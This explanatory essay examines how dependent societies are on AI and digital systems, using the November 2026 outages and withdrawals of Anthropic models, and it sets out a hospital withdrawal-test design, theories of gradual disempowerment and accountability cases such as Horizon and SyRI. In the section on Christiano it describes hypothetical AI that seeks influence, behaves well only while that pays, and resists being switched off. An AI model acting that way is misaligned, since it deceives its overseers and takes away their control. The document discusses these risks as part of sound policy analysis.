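### Six days in November

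Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's office software, US air traffic control, the largest US bank and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Protos (2026) lists several more that week, including one at the payroll company Workday.

| Service | Began | Duration | Scale | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | 23 hours 50 minutes | Users in more than 70 countries | A dormant software defect and an overload |
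| Air traffic control | 13 November | 4 hours 45 minutes | 17 of 22 regional centres; about 12,462 flights cancelled that day, not all because of the failure | A new router that flooded the network |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Several hours | Slow payments at the bank, and at others dealing with it | A software bug |
| NSA internal network | 17 November | Not disclosed | Some internal systems | "Routine maintenance" |

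Microsoft's explanation appears in International Business Times' *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. In July the company had released a fix for its gateway servers, which carry traffic to its e-mail service. The fix contained a defect that caused no trouble for more than three months. On 12 November, traffic from Microsoft's Teams program moved onto the same servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was offline for another reason. When US use peaked, the defect froze some servers. Their traffic moved to the others and froze those too, until more than 80% had stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had missed the defect because they used less powerful machines and different patterns of traffic.

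An executive later told colleagues that the component had been through "roughly ten years worth of acceptable failures", according to a memo seen by Reuters and described in HeadTopics' *Microsoft declares Code Red after historic 24-hour outage disrupted global services*. That sounds like the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, although one phrase in a memo is too little evidence to conclude that Microsoft's standards had slipped.

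The air traffic failure began at a remote radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a router. Bryan Bedford, who heads the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told Congress that a technician had forced the installation through without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. He said this flooded a backup copper line with signals, which spread across the network, as reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router.

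A service can have a good plan for stopping safely even if its plan for continuing through a failure is poor. During the FAA network failure, controllers reported intermittent radar and radio on both their primary and backup lines, according to Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). The backup could not keep flights running because the same flood had reached it. The service still failed safely because the FAA stopped departures and controllers used the remaining radio and radar to land nearly 3,500 aircraft already in the air, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports.

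### Was AI the cause?

Microsoft said its outage had nothing to do with a cyber-attack or AI, and Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related" in the air traffic failure (International Business Times, *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?*, 2026). Each organisation had a reason to protect its reputation, but each also gave a detailed account of an ordinary technical fault that would explain the failure without AI.

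Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI was to blame after all, but his evidence is very weak. Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America's Cyber Defenses* (2026) reports that he was passing on the view of someone in the technology industry, whom he declined to name, that AI programs which rewrite code were overrunning old systems.

Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, claimed instead that AI was finding so many security flaws that organisations were rushing to install several fixes at a time on systems that could not handle them. He called this view preliminary, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, he excluded the air traffic failure, which he attributed to physical upgrades.

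Microsoft's outage doesn't fit Warner's claim well either. The defect arrived in a fix, but the company had rolled that fix out over several weeks, and ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes an executive saying that nobody saw a problem during the rollout. JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* repeats an FBI official's statement that the bug came from a software release that morning, which may or may not have been a security fix.

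The claim fits the NSA best. The agency mentioned only maintenance, but Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said its systems had failed to restart properly after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Two senators said in a letter, reported by Freedom Bunker, that AI had found those flaws. But Kiss 104 FM's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026) cites a source who told The New York Times that the network had been unstable for weeks, so the patch may not fully explain the outage.

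The outages show that people depend on digital systems in general, such as e-mail, routers and payment software. They would not show dependence on AI even if Warner were right about all four. They are still instructive, because a hospital that lost its AI system would fall back on the same people, telephones and paper.

### Phones and paper

For most users, losing Microsoft 365 meant losing e-mail, and many hospitals kept working by telephone. Unity Health Toronto declared a Code Grey, an alert for failed infrastructure, and asked patients with urgent questions about appointments to call its main line. It said the outage did not affect patient care, according to AM800 CKLW's *Microsoft outage disrupts workday for thousands of users in Canada, U.S*. University Health Network, also in Toronto, said the same. The Montreal university hospital CHUM warned that the outage was affecting appointment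 requests.

New Brunswick's deputy premier said the province's contingency plan had gone as intended, while Nova Scotia Health warned of significant delays in communicating with patients (HeadTopics, *Microsoft Outage Exposes Critical Healthcare and Government Digital Vulnerabilities*). The German state of Brandenburg reported slight restrictions that did not affect its work (Deutschlandfunk, *Microsoft-Panne*, 2026).

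England's National Health Service had more trouble. In Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*, a spokesperson said staff were using "other IT systems or paper records" to maintain essential care. A union leader said staff taking emergency calls could not pass on patients' details in the normal way, creating a "massive backlog", though life-threatening call-outs seemed unaffected. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that hospitals cancelled some operations and that the outage disrupted urgent referrals, including for cancer.

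This doesn't prove that Toronto had prepared better than England. Its hospitals may send less clinical work by e-mail. Each organisation also judged its own performance within a day or so, which was too early to count delayed harm. If a cancer referral went astray that Thursday, the harm might appear months later.

A Microsoft outage showed that Worcestershire County Council in England depended on e-mail in a way that would have been easy to overlook. Its telephones and online forms kept working, but people could not log in to its social care portals for adults and children, because the portals confirmed each login by e-mail. International Business Times' *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026) reports that the council gave out telephone numbers for urgent referrals instead.

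A broader failure at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham brought down computers at more than 12 hospitals for most of a day. Staff switched to paper forms and kept treating patients, except for some elective outpatient procedures, according to WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026). But paper was apparently not enough for transferring patients elsewhere. One man who had recently had surgery stayed in hospital because staff could not complete the electronic documents for his move to a recovery centre.

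### Taking the AI away

Governments and companies have also withdrawn AI models themselves. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the most advanced models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. DiMolfetta reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) that the company would disable both for all customers. The government had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Customers could presumably use older versions of Claude in the meantime, so most probably had a worse model for a few weeks rather than none.

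The larger withdrawal began earlier that year, on 27 February, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. "We don't need it," Trump wrote in a post quoted by CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. But he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out.

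The six-month delay suggests that the Pentagon needed Claude, at least for a while. Claude was then the only AI model running on the Pentagon's classified networks, although an official said that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, could be used there. The delay does not prove that any military task would have failed without Claude, since approving new software for classified work takes time even if the old software is only a convenience.

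Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Department of Health and Human Services had given Claude to all its staff only in December, under a deal that cost each agency $1 for a year. It began disabling the tool at once. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* describes other uses, such as writing reports at the Department of Commerce and a trial of Claude for coding at a national laboratory. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days, according to NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot As Federal Agencies Retreat* (2026).

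Little public evidence shows what staff could not replace. On the night of the order, FedScoop asked the White House and about 20 agencies for their plans and got no immediate reply. Someone who had used Claude for two months could probably still write a report without it. The State Department showed that it could change suppliers, but its staff still had a chatbot, so the switch did not show how they would have worked without one.

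In late August, about when the six months ran out, a federal judge ruled that the government's actions were "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026)). A week later, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said the department still classed Anthropic as a supply chain risk (FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026)). The agencies had stopped using Claude because of a political dispute, and had no reason to measure what they lost.

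### How to run a withdrawal test

A planned withdrawal can produce measurements that these accidents and disputes did not. After the November outages, Saman Zonouz, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, called in Daily Sabah for manual fallbacks and tested procedures for reversing changes. David Shipley, who runs a Canadian security company, told HeadTopics that organisations should practise their offline fallbacks regularly. A withdrawal test adds to such a drill a comparison of the service with and without AI, which shows how much is lost as well as whether the service can keep running.

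The imagined hospital should start where mistakes do little harm and staff can correct them. It has two similar clinics that each take 60 non-urgent X-rays of wrists and ankles a day, and it draws lots to decide which will work without the software. It should choose a quiet period for the first attempt. The router in Arkansas was installed on a Friday afternoon, and the FAA has since said it will reconsider when it does such work. If the hospital passes in a quiet month, it should repeat the test in a busy one, since Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they were too unlike real use.

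Next, the hospital has to staff the fallback. If each radiologist does 40 readings a day, the clinic needs one and a half radiologists. If the hospital borrows them from elsewhere, it will find out whether people can still do the work, but not whether its own staff could cover it. It should therefore record the extra hours as part of the loss.

Before the test begins, the hospital writes down what it will measure, so nobody can pick a flattering result afterwards. It might choose the share of X-rays reported within a day, the share with a serious misreading, and the hours of work. To count misreadings, a radiologist from another hospital reads every X-ray again the same day, without knowing which clinic it came from.

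These choices determine how long the test must last. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% cut-off, each clinic needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the share of a hospital's X-rays reported within a day falls from 90% to 80%, the hospital needs about 200 X-rays to detect the change, which takes four days. If serious misreadings double from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300, which takes nearly eight weeks. A week-long test can therefore detect a slowdown but will usually miss a decline in quality.

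Without the clinic that keeps the software as a comparison, the hospital could not tell whether a change in results came from the withdrawal or from different patients, which is the problem with the Polish colonoscopy study. With only two clinics, a difference might also come from the clinics themselves, so the hospital should compare each with its own earlier results, or switch which clinic has the software halfway through.

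The hospital also needs a rule for stopping early. For example, it could switch the software back on if more than 120 X-rays are waiting, or if the second reader finds 12 serious misreadings among the first 500. The chance of finding that many is less than 1% if the true rate is still 1%, and about 80% if the rate has tripled. Someone outside the department should watch the numbers, since the radiologists may want to prove that they can manage. The hospital must also plan how to bring the software back. Microsoft's servers froze again when they came back because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them, and a department with a week's backlog could have a similar problem.

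Finally, the hospital publishes the plan before the test and the results after it, whatever they are. After an accident, the people who know most may have reasons to keep quiet. In Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, the computer scientist Sheldon Jacobson said that the FAA and L3Harris might be giving different explanations because both expected lawsuits. Promising in advance to publish makes it harder for the hospital to withhold what it learns.

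The test still underestimates the danger of a supplier failure, because the clinic without software can borrow staff from a hospital where everything else is working. If the supplier fails, every department and every neighbouring hospital will need the same staff at once.

### Withholding a useful tool

If the software helps patients, the clinic that loses it will treat some of them worse, and those patients gain nothing from what the hospital learns. Medical researchers have long answered a similar objection by arguing that it is fair to give two groups different treatments as long as experts don't know which is better. A hospital that has never tested its software on its own patients is in that position, because it doesn't know whether removing the software will deprive them of a benefit or spare them a harm.

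That answer no longer holds once good evidence shows that the software works. The hospital can then have each radiologist record a reading before seeing the software's result, and send the report only after seeing both. Patients still get the full benefit of the software, and the hospital learns how well its staff read alone. But it doesn't learn whether they could get through a full day's work without the software, so it would still need some sessions with the software turned off.

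The harm from those sessions can be small. If they added one serious misreading per 100 X-rays, the clinic's 2,300 X-rays would include 23 extra. A second reader who caught nine in ten would leave two or three, in patients whose injuries were not urgent. By comparison, one day of unplanned failure would leave the whole hospital with 320 unread X-rays. The test is worth its risk to patients only if the result could change something, such as whether the managers decide to hire.

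Patients should know about the test and be able to ask for the software. An ethics committee should also check that the hospital chose the clinic for its low risk, not because its patients seldom complain. Some systems, such as collision warnings in crowded airspace, couldn't pass such a check and shouldn't be switched off for a test. Air traffic controllers can practise working without them in a simulator.

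The ethical problem is nearly reversed for a benefits office that uses a model to look for fraud. Claimants lose nothing when the office suspends the model for two months, and some honest ones avoid a false accusation. The office loses public money to undetected fraud, but it can limit the loss by having staff check a random sample of claims in the meantime.

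## Dependence on much more capable AI

A benefits office can suspend its fraud model for two months because people still do most of the work around it. Some writers on the long-term future worry about a time when AI does nearly all the work in the office and in the government that runs it. Ministers would still have the legal power to stop a system, and engineers would still know how to switch it off, but neither would do so because the country could not withstand the disruption.

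On this view dependence is dangerous in itself, because it raises the amount of harm a society will tolerate. Suppose running a country's public services without AI would cost an extra £2 billion a year. A government that sensibly compares the harm with the expense will stop using the AI if it does more than £2 billion of harm a year. Ten years later, most of the staff have left, and going without AI would cost an extra £40 billion a year. The government's laws haven't changed and it can still switch the AI off, but it will now tolerate twenty times as much harm.

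*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), lists this kind of overdependence as "enfeeblement", among the risks that can arise even if no single AI system misbehaves. But delegating work to AI does not by itself mean losing control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They use the term permanent disempowerment only when people have lost meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it.

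### Christiano's slow failure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early account of how people might lose that influence without noticing when it happened. He started from the fact that machine learning is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, wants less crime but can measure only reported crime. If a powerful system is told to lower that figure, the easiest way may be to suppress complaints and make people feel safer than they are.

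At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complex, people need AI to find the problems too, and that AI also pursues something easy to measure. Many people sense that something has gone wrong, but they are also getting richer, and experts disagree about whether things are really worse than under ordinary lobbying and corruption. Christiano expected that some states might "really put on the brakes" but would quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily.

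The second half of Christiano's account is more violent. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well as long as good behaviour brings them more of it. Meanwhile, society hands over so much to automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. A war or a serious cyber-attack then sets off such a failure. Christiano thought that people could hardly withstand this without first making a large, deliberate effort to reduce their dependence, "which might itself be very expensive".

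In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared the situation to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. Anyone who wanted to reverse this would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could also stop them. Only the first obstacle is dependence, since the second rests on the separate and more disputed assumption that the AI would resist.

Christiano was describing what failure would look like, but in the discussion under his post he wrote that his median expectation was that people would make AI do what they intend well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that the slow stage would last. He argued that if AI were fairly trustworthy, people would immediately use it to repair the damage, and if they had already lost the power to reverse things, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the slow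 stage might look brief to an onlooker. If it were brief, there would be little time to rebuild staff and skills.

### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the gradual part of this account into a general argument that does not assume that AI seeks power. They begin by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, both because people steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because the systems cannot run without people. They think the second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people to run it.

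They then ask what happens when AI removes the need for people. Companies pay wages because they need workers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. Earlier machines took over only some tasks, but sufficiently capable AI could take over nearly all tasks, including deciding what to make and where to invest.

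A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that relies on income tax has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content, and one that wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will obey. If a government got its revenue from a few AI companies and used machines for policing, it would lose much less by neglecting or mistreating its people. Elections might continue, but ministers would increasingly rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws.

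Culture has depended on people to keep it alive, so ideas that were fatal to the communities that adopted them tended to die out too. If AI produces most of the books, videos and conversation, an idea can spread even if it is useless or harmful to the people who hold it.

When the economy, the government or culture works against people, they usually use one of the others to correct it. Voters who dislike what companies do can elect a government to regulate them, for instance, and journalists can expose a corrupt government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this remedy fails if all three gradually stop serving people at the same time. In their scenario, AI companies use their profits to influence policy, the government is reluctant to restrain the companies that fund it, and people come to see the arrangement as normal through AI-made culture. People might eventually lack the resources even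 to look after themselves, without anyone having planned it or any machine having rebelled.

Nearly all of this is argument, and the best data concern states that live on oil or other natural resources. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues use these states as a partial precedent because their governments depend less on citizens' work. But these states still need people for almost everything else, so they cannot show what would happen if a government needed nobody. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wanted the paper to include more concrete scenarios and more factual claims of this kind. The evidence that people lose skills when they use AI is mixed and comes from studies of single tasks.

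*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes institutions that spend so much on visible crises that they lose the experts who could challenge the AI's decisions. People still vote and hold office, but rebuilding that expertise costs more than any institution will pay. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity passes the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal right to contest decisions. These numbers follow from Sahoo's assumptions and should not be read as a forecast.

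### Who would own the machines

The most detailed criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough. The critic accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that this would make them poor. People own the companies, so they would receive the profits from AI, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems themselves earned.

People could lose every job to AI and still be far better off, but they would depend on taxes for their share of the gains. In a hypothetical economy, workers receive 60 of the 100 produced each year. AI then takes every job and raises output to 1,000, all of which goes to the owners of capital. A 20% tax would give everyone else 200 to share, more than three times what workers used to earn. But they could no longer strike for a larger share, as workers can today. They would have to rely on their votes,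 and on a government that still felt bound by them.

The critic largely accepts this and expects the same forces to concentrate power among a small number of owners and officials, but doubts that those few would lose control as well. As long as AI does what its users want, the critic sees no reason why presidents and the heads of AI companies would let that happen. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. The critic guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Concentrated power would still be bad for hospital patients and benefit claimants.

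Whether the few could agree depends on how permanent a lead would be. In a simple example, two countries each gain 3 points a year if both limit their reliance on AI, and 1 point a year if neither does. A country that breaks the agreement gets 5 points that year, while the other gets nothing and then abandons the agreement. The cheater gains 2 extra points once but loses 2 in every later year, so both countries do better by keeping their word if they expect to deal with each other for long. That is the critic's reason for optimism. But if one year's lead were enough to win for good, the cheated country could not retaliate, and the agreement would probably collapse. In his prediction about states that brake, Christiano implicitly assumes something closer to this second case.

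### Votes, resistance and better advice

The critic also thinks that AI could strengthen oversight. Everyone might have an assistant that follows politics and tells them when a law is against their interests, something few people now have time to find out for themselves. Because the change would be gradual, people could also study it as it happened and respond with better tools than they have today.

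This depends on people wanting to hear the truth. The critic's own best attempt to defend the theory describes a world of about 20 leading AI companies in which most customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks. A shrinking minority of customers buys honest assistants. Gradual change can also make it harder to respond if the people who would do so are leaving year by year, as the radiologists did in the imagined hospital.

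In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argues that corrigible AI would solve this problem. Roughly, an AI system is corrigible if it helps people correct it or shut it down instead of resisting. Corrigibility would deal with Christiano's second obstacle but not necessarily the first, since a system that lets people switch it off can still be too useful to give up. A corrigible system might help people prepare a fallback if they asked for one and were willing to pay for it.

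In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the theory of Kulveit and colleagues on sociological grounds. In his view, they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can ruin a sound bank by making customers withdraw their money, and fear of AI could likewise produce strikes, bans or a change of government long before AI could do what people feared. Jedlička uses his historical comparisons mainly as illustrations, so his criticism is also an argument rather than an empirical finding, and he counts lock-in and people's attachment to AI among the forces at work.

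The subpostmasters in the Horizon affair organised and eventually won, but they won in a court that could hear their case without using Horizon. Opposition is a safeguard, but it needs an institution that can still work and establish the facts without the system in dispute.

### The electricity comparison

Electricity is good evidence that a society can be unable to do without a technology and still control it. People have depended on electricity for generations without giving up self-government. A modern country would be in serious trouble within days if it lost its grid, which can't be said of losing today's AI. Yet voters still change governments, and regulators still control what power companies charge. Dependence even helped, because it gave politicians a strong reason to regulate.

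The comparison with the electricity grid is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because a grid does not make decisions. It powers a hospital but does not influence which patients the doctors treat first. An AI system that ranks patients, drafts laws or advises a minister does part of the work of governing, and it could also advise on whether to keep using AI. Electricity also made workers more productive, so employers and governments still needed them. Finally, everybody notices a power cut, but slightly worse decisions are hard to detect.

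Some uses of AI resemble the electricity grid more than others. A hospital's X-ray software is like a utility because managers and health ministers can judge it from outside. If AI also set the hospital's budget, wrote its reports to the ministry and drafted the ministry's replies, hardly anyone would be left outside to judge it. Customers can often switch from one AI model to another, as the US State Department did within days, while few homes can choose between two grids. This competition protects customers from a bad supplier, but it doesn't make them less dependent on AI.

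### The developers' pauses

Some AI developers paused part of their work in August and September 2026, which is some evidence that companies can pause despite competition. But these pauses are not a test of Christiano's claim that whoever slows down falls behind, because his claim is about whole states over a longer period.

A pause that only interrupts training is also weak evidence about dependence, because no hospital or benefits office can rely on an unfinished model. The burden falls on the developer, and the public loses little or nothing straight away. Withdrawing a model that essential services already use would be a harder test. The closest case is Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June, when customers could presumably fall back on older ones.

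## Who can be made to answer

The AI developers that paused their work in 2026 did so voluntarily. A hospital or benefits office that depends on a harmful system has much less reason to stop using it, and a court, an auditor or a newspaper may have to force the institution to explain itself. Investigators first need to find out whose mistake caused the harm, but so many people help to build and run an AI system that each can often blame someone else.

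### One wrongful refusal

Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit. Her doctor has written that she can walk 200 metres on a good day and hardly at all on most others. Software shortens this to "can walk 200 metres", and a caseworker refuses the claim. Four parties contributed to the mistake:

- The company that developed the language model released a new version in the spring, which writes shorter summaries. Its terms of use tell customers to check them.
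- The supplier that built the summarising tool tested it on 500 letters, but did so before the new version came out.
- The ministry bought the tool to save time, and then raised each caseworker's target from 10 claims a day to 20.
- The caseworker has about 22 minutes for each claim. Reading a whole file takes 40, so she read only the summary.

All four can defend themselves. The developer gave a warning, the supplier ran a test, the ministry left the decision to a person, and the caseworker met her target. Yet the woman would probably have got her money if any one of them had acted differently.

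Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who studies technology, described this as the problem of many hands in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified three more barriers to holding anyone to account. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while refusing liability for them. She thought people can still be at fault for a mistake that many of them contributed to. She recommended making software producers pay for the harm their products cause, even if nobody can prove that the producers were careless.

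The caseworker's name is on the refusal, so she is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a worker with little control over an automated system can take the blame, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and decided not to charge the company. The driver had made a serious mistake, but federal accident investigators also found that Uber had assessed the risks badly and done too little to keep its drivers alert.

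In the benefits case, an investigator would need the doctor's letter, the summary, the test results and a record of which version of the model wrote the summary. The ministry has the first two, but the supplier and the developer have the rest and may treat them as trade secrets. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) examines government systems that officials paused or cancelled. It reports that Los Angeles County gave up a trial of software that scored families for risk to children, because the county could not see how the software calculated the scores.

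Contracts can also leave the public body to pay when a system fails. According to Redden and colleagues, Indiana's contract for an automated welfare system bound the state even though the system did not work as promised and thousands of people were refused food stamps, health cover and other benefits. The state and the company sued each other. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes an Arkansas program that cut disabled people's home care hours. After courts ruled against it, the state had to pay $460,000 to three of them. The organisation that developed the program paid nothing, and hundreds of other people who had lost care got no compensation.

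The woman in the example shouldn't have to work out which of the four parties was at fault. The ministry refused her claim, so it could answer to her for the whole mistake and then try to recover the cost from the supplier. The ministry would need a contract that gives it the test results, notice of every new version, and compensation for faults.

### The presumption that the computer was right

If the ministry prosecuted the woman for fraud, an English criminal court would start by presuming that the ministry's software was working properly. That presumption helped the Post Office convict subpostmasters on Horizon's figures. It replaced section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which, according to Computer Weekly, required computer evidence to come with proof that the computer was operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended the change.

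According to EWI, a British institute for expert witnesses, a defendant can challenge the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and whoever relies on its evidence must then prove that it was working. But she has to find the first sign of a fault herself, and her opponents hold the error logs, so if she knows only that the software's figure is wrong, she may have nothing to show the court.

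The presumption also makes it easy to assume that a program that usually works also worked in the disputed case. Suppose benefits software handles 100,000 claims and is right about 99.9% of them, but wrongly reports an overpayment in the other 100. If it correctly identifies 100 people who cheated, half of the 200 people it accuses are innocent. A court that relied on the 99.9% figure would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence against each person accused.

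The government reopened the question in January 2025 with the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence that ran until April. The ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records. The reform would presumably cover an AI summary of a phone call but not a recording of the call.

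Ministers had a reasonable worry about going further. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports their warning that trials could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, because a fraud case can involve thousands of digital documents. Computer Weekly reports that the judge in the Horizon trial also saw no simple replacement for the rule.

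BCS, the professional body for IT, told the ministry that the presumption was "increasingly unfit". Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has campaigned on the subject for years, wanted experts to write and regularly update a code of practice for judges and lawyers. Academics at Probable Futures warned that any reform would need money for training. A cheaper first step would be to make prosecutors hand over the software's record of known faults before they use its output. Defendants would then know where to look for errors, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the software was perfect.

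The legal presumption that computers work correctly was still in force after the first volume of the Horizon inquiry's final report was published in July 2025. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, called for urgent reform. It cited reports from August 2025 that the courts service had covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost. Keir Starmer's government, which had asked for evidence on the presumption, ended in 2026, apparently without changing it.

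### What has stopped systems

Redden and colleagues looked for cancelled automated systems, including those that never led to a public inquiry. In 2020 they asked experts and searched news reports and official documents in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. They found 61 systems that had been paused, cancelled or banned. They then studied 12 in detail, four each in policing, child welfare and fraud detection, and interviewed 23 people.

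| What contributed to the decision | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| An official body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |

Several of these reasons applied to many of the systems, so the numbers add up to more than 61. The most common reason was that officials doubted whether the system worked. That is encouraging, because it suggests that evidence can persuade them. But officials may also find it easier to say that a system was ineffective than to admit that it was unfair.

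The 19 legal actions include nine votes by city councils to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. Redden and colleagues count ten challenges in court, of which eight had succeeded and one was still undecided. A study of cancelled systems will mostly miss lawsuits that failed, so these figures don't show that people who sue usually win.

Officials had put only 31 of the 61 systems to use before dropping them, and those cases are the most relevant to dependence. Government reviews or legal challenges led to 18 of the cancellations, and 17 involved critical or investigative press coverage. Another 18 of the 61 cases were bans or moratoria, mostly on facial recognition, that Redden and colleagues classed as pre-emptive. These are less relevant because a city loses little by banning a tool before its police rely on it.

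The study cannot show that press coverage causes cancellations, because it has no comparison group. Journalists investigated 24 of the 61 cancelled systems, or 39%. If they investigated the same share of the systems still running, there would be no visible link between coverage and cancellation.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 systems that critics had tried to stop, including some that survived. They searched three databases of AI incidents, among other sources. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems, but the researchers chose cases for variety and good documentation, so that proportion doesn't measure how often such campaigns succeed. They drew up a timeline for each case and found that campaigns tended to go through the same phases. Somebody discovers the system or its harm, critics gather and publicise evidence, the owner responds, and the owner or an authority decides what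 to do. The last phase is what happens after the system has gone.

In these timelines, consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them. Stand-alone programs such as chatbots were also much easier to abandon than programs that other work depended on. When courts ruled against the Arkansas program, disabled people still needed someone to decide how much care they would get, and officials scrambled to train human assessors. This fits the idea that dependence prolongs the use of harmful systems, although the evidence comes from reading 40 public records, not from a statistical test.

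Most owners who stopped using a system did so by choice. Oregon dropped a tool that screened calls about child abuse two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. Getting a court to stop a system took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement.

Stopping a system often does little for the people it has already harmed. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where a system had been in use, its owner did not review past decisions. The seller can also keep doing business elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, the company that made it renamed itself Geolitica. It still had contracts with dozens of other American cities.

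### SyRI

A Dutch case shows that a court can stop a system without knowing how it works. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) compared files from tax, benefit and other public bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. It could draw on 17 categories of data. If it flagged someone, an inspectorate could submit a risk report, which might stay on a register for two years. The law did not require officials to tell the person about the report.

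Several civil society groups and two individuals sued the state, and a trade union confederation joined them. They described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models. The government replied that SyRI only compared existing facts using a simple decision tree.

The Hague District Court (2020) could not check the government's description of SyRI, because the government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators. The government feared that citizens would adapt their behaviour if they knew the indicators. The judges accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, but noted that the law would allow it. They also found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed.

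Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a government that interferes with private life must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the rights of the people affected. In its case summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, The Hague District Court explains that the law failed this test because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court therefore declared that the law had no binding effect. ESCR-Net, a human rights network, attributes the decision partly to the state's failure to show that the system was transparent and verifiable.

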